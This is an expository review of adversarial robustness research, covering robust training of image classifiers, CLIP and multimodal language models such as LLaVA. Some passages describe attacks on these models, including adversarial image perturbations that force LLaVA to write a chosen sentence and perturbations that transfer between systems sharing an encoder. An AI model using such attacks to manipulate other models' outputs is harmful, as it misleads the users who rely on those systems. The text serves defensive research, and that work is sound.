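Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$, which is close to random guessing. After seeing $n$ examples, a learner can infer only that new positive examples will be scattered around some vector $\bar z$ and new negative ones around $-\bar z$. If $n$ is small, every component of $\bar z$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, so the attacker is allowed to subtract $\bar z$ from each positive example and add it to each negative one. Both classes are then centred at zero, and no classifier can tell them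 apart.

This attacker makes the same change to every example of a class and doesn't need to know the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the lower bound therefore also applies to a worst-case fixed shift in the data. Natural shifts are presumably much milder.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. MNIST's handwritten digits are almost black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on that dataset. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

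The Gaussian model is too simple because its learner, unlike a real network, never needs adversarial training. The average of enough clean examples is already a robust classifier.

### Unlabelled images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the additional examples don't need labels. In the Gaussian model, a few labelled examples give a rough classifier, which can then label all the others. If $\tilde y_i$ is the guessed label of example $i$ and $y_i$ the true one, the average of the guessed labels times the examples is

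$$\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i x_i = \left(\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i\right)\theta^\star + \text{noise},$$

and the noise shrinks as the number of examples $\tilde n$ grows. If the guesses are right two-thirds of the time, the bracket is one-third. The estimate is then too short but points in the right direction, which is all a linear classifier needs. This takes only a constant factor more examples than learning with true labels.

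For real images, they propose robust self-training:

1. Train a network on the labelled images without attacks.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train the final network on both sets with attacks.

The third step uses TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty measures how much an attack can change the network's predicted probabilities. It doesn't depend on the true label, which helps explain why unlabelled images are useful.

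Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10. They used a classifier to pick the images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. The table gives accuracy under the most successful of the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks they tried.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
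| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | The same 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

The last two rows use the same images. The network trained with attacks withstands the test attacks on 62.5% of images, while the one trained without them has better clean accuracy but no measurable robustness. An attack budget of 8/255 is too large to reveal a slight improvement in an undefended network, but it would reveal robustness anywhere near 62.5%.

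Adding the extra images to TRADES raised robust accuracy by about 7 points and clean accuracy by almost 5, so part of the robust gain came from better classification in general. The experiment predates AutoAttack, which would probably lower all of the robust scores somewhat.

On SVHN, labelling the extra images added little robustness. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 images and trained on these together with the 73,000 labelled ones, which raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

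Whether the images are relevant matters more. Carmon and colleagues also analysed a case where only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples are relevant to the task. The learner then needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant examples. If one in ten is relevant, it needs ten times as many relevant examples and so a hundred times as many in total. Only a small part of a web-scale collection is relevant to any one classification task, so if this result holds even roughly for real images, the collection is much less useful for robustness than its size suggests.

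### Pre-training with attacks

Carmon and colleagues chose images similar to CIFAR-10's, but adversarial training can also benefit from images collected for a different task. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) shrank ImageNet images to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels and adversarially trained a network on them. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, again with adversarial training, for only five passes through the data.

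| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked at 8/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy was about 10 points higher than the previous best, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Higher clean accuracy therefore can't explain this gain, unlike many of the gains on natural shifts in earlier sections.

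The size of the gain is less certain. Carmon and colleagues note that a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts lowers the CIFAR-10 score from 57.4% to 52.9%, measured on a tenth of the test set. That is still 7 points above the 45.8% of the network trained from scratch, which might also do worse under so many restarts.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that pre-training without attacks gave no substantial robustness, and neither did pre-training with attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class. But their adversarial fine-tuning lasted only five passes through CIFAR-10, which gives an ordinary network little time to become robust, so ordinary pre-training might still help when fine-tuning lasts longer.

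The robustness doesn't seem to depend on having seen similar objects. Removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by only about one point in a smaller network. Much of the robustness also comes from the pre-trained features themselves. When Hendrycks and colleagues froze the pre-trained network and adversarially trained only its last layer, its robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than that of networks trained entirely on those datasets. By contrast, training a new classifier against adaptive attacks on the ordinary DINO features that Rando and colleagues studied worked only at low attack budgets.

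### Ordinary pre-trained weights as a starting point

Adversarial training can take at least ten times as long as ordinary training, so pre-training a large network with attacks requires a lot of compute. Downloading an ordinarily pre-trained network and using attacks only during fine-tuning would require less. Liu and colleagues tried this on ImageNet as part of ARES-Bench, with three PGD steps per training image and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

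| Network | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 60.2% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K labels | 77.5% | 59.2% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

SimMIM, like MAE, learns by filling in hidden parts of images. All the scores come from 1,000 test images, which gives each a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the three Swin-B networks are about equally robust. However, the network that started from ImageNet-21K weights was competitive after 100 passes through the data, while training from scratch took 300.

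Augmenting the images used in adversarial training helped far more than pre-training. Without augmentation, Liu and colleagues' smaller model, Swin-S, had 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Random distortions raised this to 49.7%, and adding Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised it to 54.9%. Together, they added about 6 points using the same 1.3 million images, whereas pre-training Swin-B on 14 million images added 0.1.

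This fits the earlier results. Augmentation gives the network more varied images during adversarial training, as the extra images did for Carmon and colleagues, whereas the ImageNet-21K images were used only before adversarial training began. However, the Swin-B networks were already trained with both kinds of augmentation, which may have left less for pre-training to improve.

Pre-trained weights can still help indirectly by making larger networks practical to train. Liu and colleagues say that ImageNet-21K weights let them train a larger model without a huge amount of computation. Their most robust network, Swin-L, reached 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best model they took from RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, was XCiT-L, which reached 49.6%.

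### Did poor tuning cause the CLIP result?

Starting adversarial training from CLIP lowered the ViT-B's robust accuracy by 7 points, too much to be sampling error. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to CLIP's training on text. They observed that adversarial training seemed to rebuild the image encoder, and argue that this was necessary because the encoder no longer had a text encoder to match.

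Poor tuning could explain the result equally well. The appendix gives one basic recipe for transformers, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ and heavy augmentation, and no separate settings for CLIP. A learning rate that works for training from random weights can erase what a pre-trained network has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for training from scratch and 0.001 for fine-tuning.

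If the learning rate did wipe out CLIP's features, the network would have had to relearn ImageNet from adversarial examples. It may also have had less time to do so, because the recipe specifies 300 passes only for networks without pre-trained weights. Either problem would explain why even clean accuracy was 6 points below that of a randomly initialized network. One would also expect too high a learning rate to cause the rebuilding that Liu and colleagues saw.

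The experiment also lacks a ViT-B that started from ImageNet-21K weights. If that network had done just as badly, the cause would more likely be the training recipe than CLIP's pre-training on captions. CLIP was a bad starting point under these settings, and a few runs with lower learning rates would show whether it could do better.

### Attacks during web-scale pre-training

AdvXL, a method published by Wang and others in 2024, uses attacks in both pre-training and fine-tuning. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), it first trains on image-text pairs from the web, much as CLIP does but with adversarial perturbations, and then undergoes adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues also used attacks in both stages, but its pre-training used labels instead of captions.

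Malik and colleagues tested how well this robustness transfers to tasks other than ImageNet. For each robust encoder $\phi_r$, they trained a linear map $W$ to make $W\phi_r(x)$ point in the same direction as CLIP's representation $\phi_c(x)$ of the same image. The encoder can then classify images zero-shot using CLIP's text representations. Under a 10-step PGD attack at 1/255, the two largest AdvXL encoders stayed accurate on a range of datasets. Networks adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, including a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101, were noticeably less accurate.

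Malik and colleagues conclude that both scale and learning from images and text together matter. Their test can't fully separate the two, because the AdvXL encoders differ from the ImageNet ones in size, amount of data and use of captions. It also favours encoders whose features already resemble CLIP's, and CLIP-style training would be expected to produce such features. But the result shows that adversarial pre-training on web data can produce a robust encoder for many tasks, which ordinary CLIP training doesn't do.

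Researchers can estimate how much adversarial training could improve with more data and computing power by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict the performance of large training runs from smaller ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) combines scaling laws with a human evaluation. Human judgements matter because a large enough perturbation can change what an image shows. If people no longer see a cat, a classifier that still labels the image "cat" isn't necessarily better, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target.

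### The cost on natural shifts

Adversarial training makes most networks less accurate on natural shifts. The table compares three versions of Swin-B from ARES-Bench. The adversarially trained version did not use ImageNet-21K.

| Test set | Ordinary training | With ImageNet-21K pre-training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unmodified | 83.4 | 85.1 | 76.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 72.3 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
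| ObjectNet | 25.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 35.8 | 51.8 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6 | 59.1 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.4 | 45.1 | 39.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 17.9 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet-C (1 − mCE) | 45.6 | 56.4 | 39.3 |
| Average of all ten sets | 46.7 | 53.3 | 42.0 |

Adversarial training lowered the average by 4.7 points, while pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised it by 6.6. The losses from adversarial training were largest on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Adversarial training added about 7 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but pre-training added more.

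Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the kind of detail the networks use. They filtered fine detail out of images and measured how much of it each network needed to classify an image correctly. On their scale, the ordinary Swin-B needed 28.1 and the adversarially trained one 21.6. Coarse detail mostly conveys shape, which drawings preserve. Relying on shape doesn't help much with an unusual viewpoint, because the viewpoint changes the shape too.

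Most of the loss on ImageNetV2 comes from lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points. The line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts that this would lower ImageNetV2 accuracy by 7.3 points, and it fell by 7.8. Accuracy on ImageNet-A is especially sensitive to clean accuracy, which probably accounts for much of the 23-point drop there.

An ordinary ResNet-101 scores 77.3% on ImageNet, half a point more than the adversarially trained Swin-B. It does slightly better on ImageNetV2 (65.7%) and ObjectNet (19.1%), but much worse on ImageNet-R (38.7%) and ImageNet-Sketch (26.4%). The adversarially trained Swin-B is therefore quite robust for its clean accuracy, but it is still less accurate than an ordinary Swin-B on most of these datasets. In Taori and colleagues' terms, it can have positive effective robustness and negative relative robustness. Part of Swin-B's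 advantage over ResNet-101 may come from its newer architecture, though.

Other networks show similar losses, with the average falling from 34.1 to 30.2 for ResNet-50 and from 51.0 to 44.4 for ConvNeXt-L. The gains on drawings are less consistent. ResNet-50 improved on ImageNet-R but did slightly worse on ImageNet-Sketch, and Wide-ResNet-50 did worse on both.

ViT-B is an exception, because its average rose from 35.8 to 39.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacks work as data augmentation for an architecture with few built-in assumptions about images. However, the ViT-B trained without attacks was a weak classifier, and the adversarial training recipe included Mixup and other strong augmentation, so the recipe alone could explain the improvement.

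Adversarial training may remove the robustness to natural shifts gained from pre-training. Swin-L with ImageNet-21K pre-training averages 56.9 over the ten sets. The adversarially trained Swin-L averages 44.7, less than an ordinary Swin-B trained without ImageNet-21K. If the adversarially trained Swin-L started from the ImageNet-21K weights, as Liu and colleagues' comments about larger models suggest, it lost most or all of the benefit of those weights during adversarial training.

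### A case where pre-training alone is enough

The methods above use attacks again when they adapt a network to a new task. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that this second round of attacks is unnecessary in a simple model. The proof concerns in-context learning, where a transformer receives a few labelled examples of a new task as part of its input and its weights stay fixed. The examples are clean, but an attacker may change the item the transformer has to classify.

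The tasks in this October 2026 paper are similar to Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, except that features can have different variances. Every task has the same mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, apart from a random rotation of the feature space. The attacker can make a change of limited $\ell_2$ length. After adversarial pre-training on $T$ tasks, a transformer that sees $N$ examples of a new task gets close to the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve. With high probability, the difference is at most of the order of

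$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + \frac1N.$$

Ordinary pre-training can't achieve this if the features that carry the signal have at least two different variances. A fixed gap remains even with infinitely many tasks and examples. The best weights for clean data are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, while the best weights under attack are

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget. More clean data only gives a better estimate of the first set of weights, which are the wrong ones for resisting attack.

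For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The second feature is weak but very consistent, so the best weights for clean data are 1 and 10, which give 92% clean accuracy. But an attacker who can move a point by 0.51 can shift the second feature by far more than its mean, and accuracy falls to about 1%. The best weights against this attack, which have $\tau = 1$, are 0.5 and 0.099, so the classifier relies mainly on the first feature. Its clean accuracy drops to 85%, but its accuracy under attack rises to 69%.

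If all the variances are equal, both formulas give weights that point in the same direction, and ordinary training is enough. Schmidt and colleagues' model has equal variances, which is why averaging clean examples worked there. Kumano's version is closer to the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which half a million extra images gave no measurable robustness without adversarial training.

The theorem relies on narrow assumptions. The data are Gaussian, the tasks differ only by a rotation, the attacker's change is shorter than $\mu$, and the transformer uses simplified linear attention. The transformer also needs at least as many layers as there are different variances among the signal-carrying features. Kumano used generative AI tools for critical parts of the proofs and reports checking all of them independently.

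Kumano also ran small experiments on two-class image tasks, using transformers with standard attention and different classes for pre-training and testing. On Caltech-256, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. These transformers have only six layers, and Kumano leaves open whether the approach would be useful at the scale of modern pre-training.

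## Making CLIP and multimodal language models robust to attack

In Kumano's model, a transformer that learns to withstand attacks during pre-training stays robust on new tasks without further adversarial training. Researchers can test a similar idea in practice with CLIP, because it can sort images into any categories a user names. Ordinary CLIP has almost no robustness to attacks with budgets of 1/255 or more, so researchers have to train it adversarially. If they do this on ImageNet alone, CLIP's broad pre-training might still help it stay robust on cars, flowers or satellite images.

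### Adversarial fine-tuning with class names

The obvious defence, adversarially training CLIP's image encoder as an ordinary ImageNet classifier, destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the link between images and text, according to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, kept the text in the training loss. Their method is called TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the prompt for class $k$. The score of class $k$ for an image $z$ is $f_k(z) = \cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))$, and TeCoA looks for the image encoder that solves

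$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(z)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(z)}}.$$

For each training image $x_i$, PGD searches for the change that most weakens the image's match with the correct class name $y_i$ relative to the other names. Training then updates the image encoder to strengthen that match on the changed image. The text encoder stays fixed, so the class names keep the same representations.

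Mao and colleagues report an average robustness gain of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small addition to the encoder's input and leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning worked better with the text-based loss, and prompt tuning worked better without text. The original training was fairly mild. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) lists two PGD steps per image, a budget of 1/255 and ten passes through the data, and notes that later training with ten steps and two passes gave better results.

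### Matching the original representations

Schlarmann and colleagues, who made that change, identify two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. First, it uses only the class names from training. ImageNet has a class for airliners but none for individual aircraft models, so training could erase the differences between these aircraft without raising the loss. Second, the loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a representation. Fine-tuning can therefore change that length arbitrarily, which harms systems that use the full representation, including many multimodal language models.

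Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. Its loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. PGD looks for the change that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original output for the unmodified image, and training pulls it back. The attacker may also leave the image alone, so a small loss means that clean images keep nearly the same representations as before.

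Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also protects zero-shot classification. For any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\ \le\ \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2\big)}.$$

For example, if a representation of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. This bound holds even for class names that never appear in training. But it only helps if the representation stays close to the original, which training on ImageNet can't guarantee for very different images.

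FARE can use any images, but it was trained on ImageNet to match TeCoA's training data. Two passes over ImageNet take about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training.

### Robustness on datasets outside ImageNet

Schlarmann and colleagues tested both methods with CLIP's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using the same Auto-PGD attacks that broke ordinary CLIP. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the stated perturbation budgets.

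| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

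The robustness transfers well from ImageNet to the other datasets. Under attacks of size 2/255, the stronger FARE encoder keeps 74% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet and 75% on the other datasets, while the stronger TeCoA encoder keeps 81% and 78%. TeCoA is weaker outside ImageNet mainly because its clean accuracy is lower there.

Results vary widely between the datasets in these averages. The stronger FARE encoder keeps 93% of its clean accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad categories, but only 47% on car models and 37% on aircraft models. Similar classes presumably have similar representations, so a smaller change is enough to make the encoder mistake one for another.

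One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, is almost useless for this comparison. The task is to detect whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, so random guessing would score about 50%, and the stronger FARE encoder scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack. Without PCAM, FARE's lead over TeCoA at 4/255 shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.1, although its lead at 2/255 remains.

Broad pre-training didn't make CLIP unusually robust on ImageNet itself. The stronger TeCoA encoder has 44.3% accuracy at 4/255. Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin-B has similar clean accuracy but reaches 56.2% on RobustBench under the full AutoAttack. This isn't a fair test of pre-training, because the Swin-B had far more passes of adversarial training and a different architecture. But the fine-tuned CLIP can at least attempt to classify aircraft models without more training, which a Swin-B trained on ImageNet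 labels can't do.

### The cost on clean images and natural shifts

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered average clean accuracy on the 13 datasets by 6 to 19 points, with the largest losses on specialized images. Even with the milder FARE encoder, accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite photographs fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, so its representations of these images must differ greatly from the original encoder's.

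Two of the 13 datasets are natural shifts of ImageNet:

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet-R, clean | ImageNet-R, 2/255 | ImageNet-Sketch, clean | ImageNet-Sketch, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.9% | 0.0% | 59.6% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.1% | 58.8% | 58.4% | 45.2% |
| FARE (2/255) | 85.5% | 56.5% | 59.7% | 38.3% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 74.3% | 59.2% | 54.2% | 43.0% |
| FARE (4/255) | 80.2% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 41.6% |

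The stronger TeCoA encoder has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the original CLIP but scores 13.6 points lower on ImageNet-R and 5.4 lower on ImageNet-Sketch, so it has less effective robustness. The milder TeCoA encoder gained 5.3 points on ImageNet and lost 7.8 on ImageNet-R. Radford and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted a new linear classifier to CLIP's features, so some of the loss probably comes from training on ImageNet labels rather than from the attacks. FARE doesn't use labels, and its milder version lost only 2.4 points on ImageNet-R and nothing on ImageNet-Sketch.

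Even so, the stronger FARE encoder is far more accurate on these datasets than the adversarially trained Swin-B, which scored 53.5% on ImageNet-R and 39.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. Model size and exposure to drawings during training may explain part of the gap, but a model that starts from CLIP can be substantially robust to both natural shift and attack.

Later methods mostly change what stays fixed during fine-tuning. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes several of them. PMG-AFT keeps the model's predictions close to the original CLIP's. AdvFLYP matches both features and predictions, and trains on image-text pairs from the web instead of ImageNet, so training isn't tied to one list of classes. The paper's own method adjusts the limit on movement for each image, based on how the text encoder responds nearby.

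### Does the text encoder need training too?

TeCoA and FARE leave the text encoder unchanged, so they offer no protection against attacks that alter the text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and others address this gap in *Robustness in Both Domains: CLIP Needs a Robust Text Encoder*, which introduces the LEAF-CLIP model.

Training the text encoder for robustness can't replace training the image encoder for it. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 50-step PGD at 8/255 to attack 513 images that all seven of the CLIP-style models they tested had classified correctly. LEAF-CLIP kept 3.5% accuracy, compared with 30.4% for a TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255 and 0% for ordinary CLIP. All three use the ViT-L/14 architecture. The result shows that a model trained for robustness in both domains can still be much weaker against image attacks than one trained only on the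 image side. It doesn't measure how well LEAF-CLIP withstands altered text.

### Robust encoders inside a language model

Robustness can also carry over to multimodal language models. Two of these, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, pass the output of CLIP's ViT-L/14 to a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. To get a wrong answer, an attacker changes the image to make the correct words as unlikely as possible.

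Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining anything else. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches several written by people, and scores can exceed 100.

| Image encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr), clean | COCO captions, 4/255 | VQAv2 questions, clean | VQAv2 questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
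| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

Both encoders made LLaVA far more robust, even though their adversarial fine-tuning used no captions or questions. FARE kept more of the clean performance, as one would expect, since it preserves the representations LLaVA was trained on.

They also tried to force LLaVA to write a specific sentence, such as financial advice under a picture of a train. With the original CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded on all 150 combinations of image and sentence at a budget of 2/255. It failed every time against the encoders trained at 4/255, even at a budget of 4/255. These attacks ran for 10,000 iterations, and attacks with 500 iterations succeeded much less often against the original model.

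Systems that reuse the same pre-trained encoder also share its weaknesses. Perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, although the two systems have different language models. When LLaVA used a robust encoder, the same perturbations had little or no effect.

A weak attack can easily hide how vulnerable these models are. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang and colleagues also ran 50-step PGD against LLaVA. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP still answered 57.6% of VQAv2 questions correctly at 8/255, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to zero at half that budget by combining several attacks. Wang and colleagues' questions were also easier, because they counted only those that all five tested versions of LLaVA had answered correctly before the attack.

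### Adversarial image-text training from the start

FARE trains CLIP on attacks only briefly, after CLIP has learned from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs. *Double Visual Defense*, a 2025 paper by Zeyu Wang and others, instead uses attacks throughout image-text pre-training. It also uses them during instruction tuning, when a multimodal model learns to respond to requests about images.

Malik and colleagues examined these two steps in LLaVA, using the AdvXL encoders and AdvXLCLIP, the versions without the final ImageNet stage. The attack scores in the table are for a combination of Auto-PGD attacks at 8/255. Caption scores are averages over two datasets, and question scores are averages over four.

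| Image encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, after ordinary CLIP training | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | Web pairs, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
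| AdvXL-G | Web pairs, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web pairs only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as the CLIP and FARE encoders, so model size can't explain its lead. Its caption score under attack is more than three times FARE's, and its clean scores are also higher. It is better than FARE at judging whether an object is present in an unmodified image, with an F1 score of 83.4 against FARE's 77.1, though ordinary CLIP scores 86.4. Using attacks throughout broad pre-training seems to work much better than adding them in a short final stage on ImageNet.

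AdvXLCLIP-L had both far more adversarial training and broader data than FARE, so it is unclear how much each helped. LLaVA's training may also have differed between the two. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA around the AdvXL encoders but describe FARE as a "plug-and-play" baseline, and they don't make clear whether they retrained LLaVA for it. If they didn't, a mismatch between the encoder and the rest of the model could explain part of FARE's deficit.

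### What the ImageNet-only encoder says about broad data

Of the image encoders tested in LLaVA, only ordinary CLIP did worse under attack than the ViT-B/16 adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. Malik and colleagues take this as evidence that scale with images alone isn't enough. But as in their zero-shot test, the ImageNet-only encoder is also smaller and learned from far less data, so the result provides little evidence about large-scale training on images alone. A better test would be to adversarially train a ViT-L/14 on the same web images without their text.

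Much of ViT-B/16's deficit is also present on clean images. Under attack it keeps about 13% of its clean caption score, close to FARE's 15%, while AdvXLCLIP-L keeps 43%. Its main weakness is that the features it learned from ImageNet produce poor captions. Training on ImageNet labels also does little to teach a network to read. On TextVQA, which asks about words visible in the image, ViT-B/16 scores 9.8% on clean images, against 42.9% for ordinary CLIP.

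A cleaner comparison is between AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H, which differ in whether adversarial training continued on ImageNet. The extra stage lowered the average clean caption score from 100.0 to 82.9 and the attacked score from 44.2 to 32.9. Clean accuracy on TextVQA fell from 42.3% to 21.0%. More adversarial training therefore made the whole system less robust, probably because training on a narrow dataset erased features needed for captioning and question answering. Broad data seems to help robustness carry over largely by preserving those features.

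### Adversarial training of the whole system

Malik and colleagues then used attacks during LLaVA's instruction tuning. With the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder, this raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and the question-answering score under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. They describe the drop in performance without attacks as small, with the caption score falling from 96.1 to 92.1, but the scores for individual datasets in their appendix average 88.8.

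With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the same training failed. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the attacked score stayed close to zero. Malik and colleagues conclude that a robust encoder is necessary. In the CLIP runs listed in the appendix, however, the encoder stayed frozen, so the training couldn't repair the weakest part of the system. They also compared LLaVA's visual features before and after an attack, and the cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with their fully trained robust model. A language model that receives badly altered features gets little correct information, however long it trains.

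Adding random noise to the image at test time gives ordinary CLIP some protection. It raises the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71 and brings LLaVA's attacked scores close to those of robust models, even when the attacker accounts for random noise. Malik and colleagues don't claim that this works against an attacker who knows the full defence and can adapt to it, so the result isn't comparable to white-box robustness.

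### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested two multimodal models that had no special protection against attacks, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, using untargeted PGD on a subset of VQAv2. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger budgets.

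This comparison can't show whether Llama's training data explains the difference, because the two models also differ in their image encoders, language models, instruction tuning and the way they combine images with text. Any of these could change how much a perturbation matters, and two models are too few to separate their effects. Fox and colleagues say only that architecture and training may influence robustness.

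The lower clean accuracy complicates the comparison further. Suppose an attack cuts one model's accuracy from 80% to 40% and another's from 60% to 30%. The second model's drop is smaller in percentage points, but both lose half their correct answers, and the first is still more accurate under attack. A model that often guesses from the question alone will also lose less accuracy when someone alters the image, even if it is no better at recognizing what the image shows.

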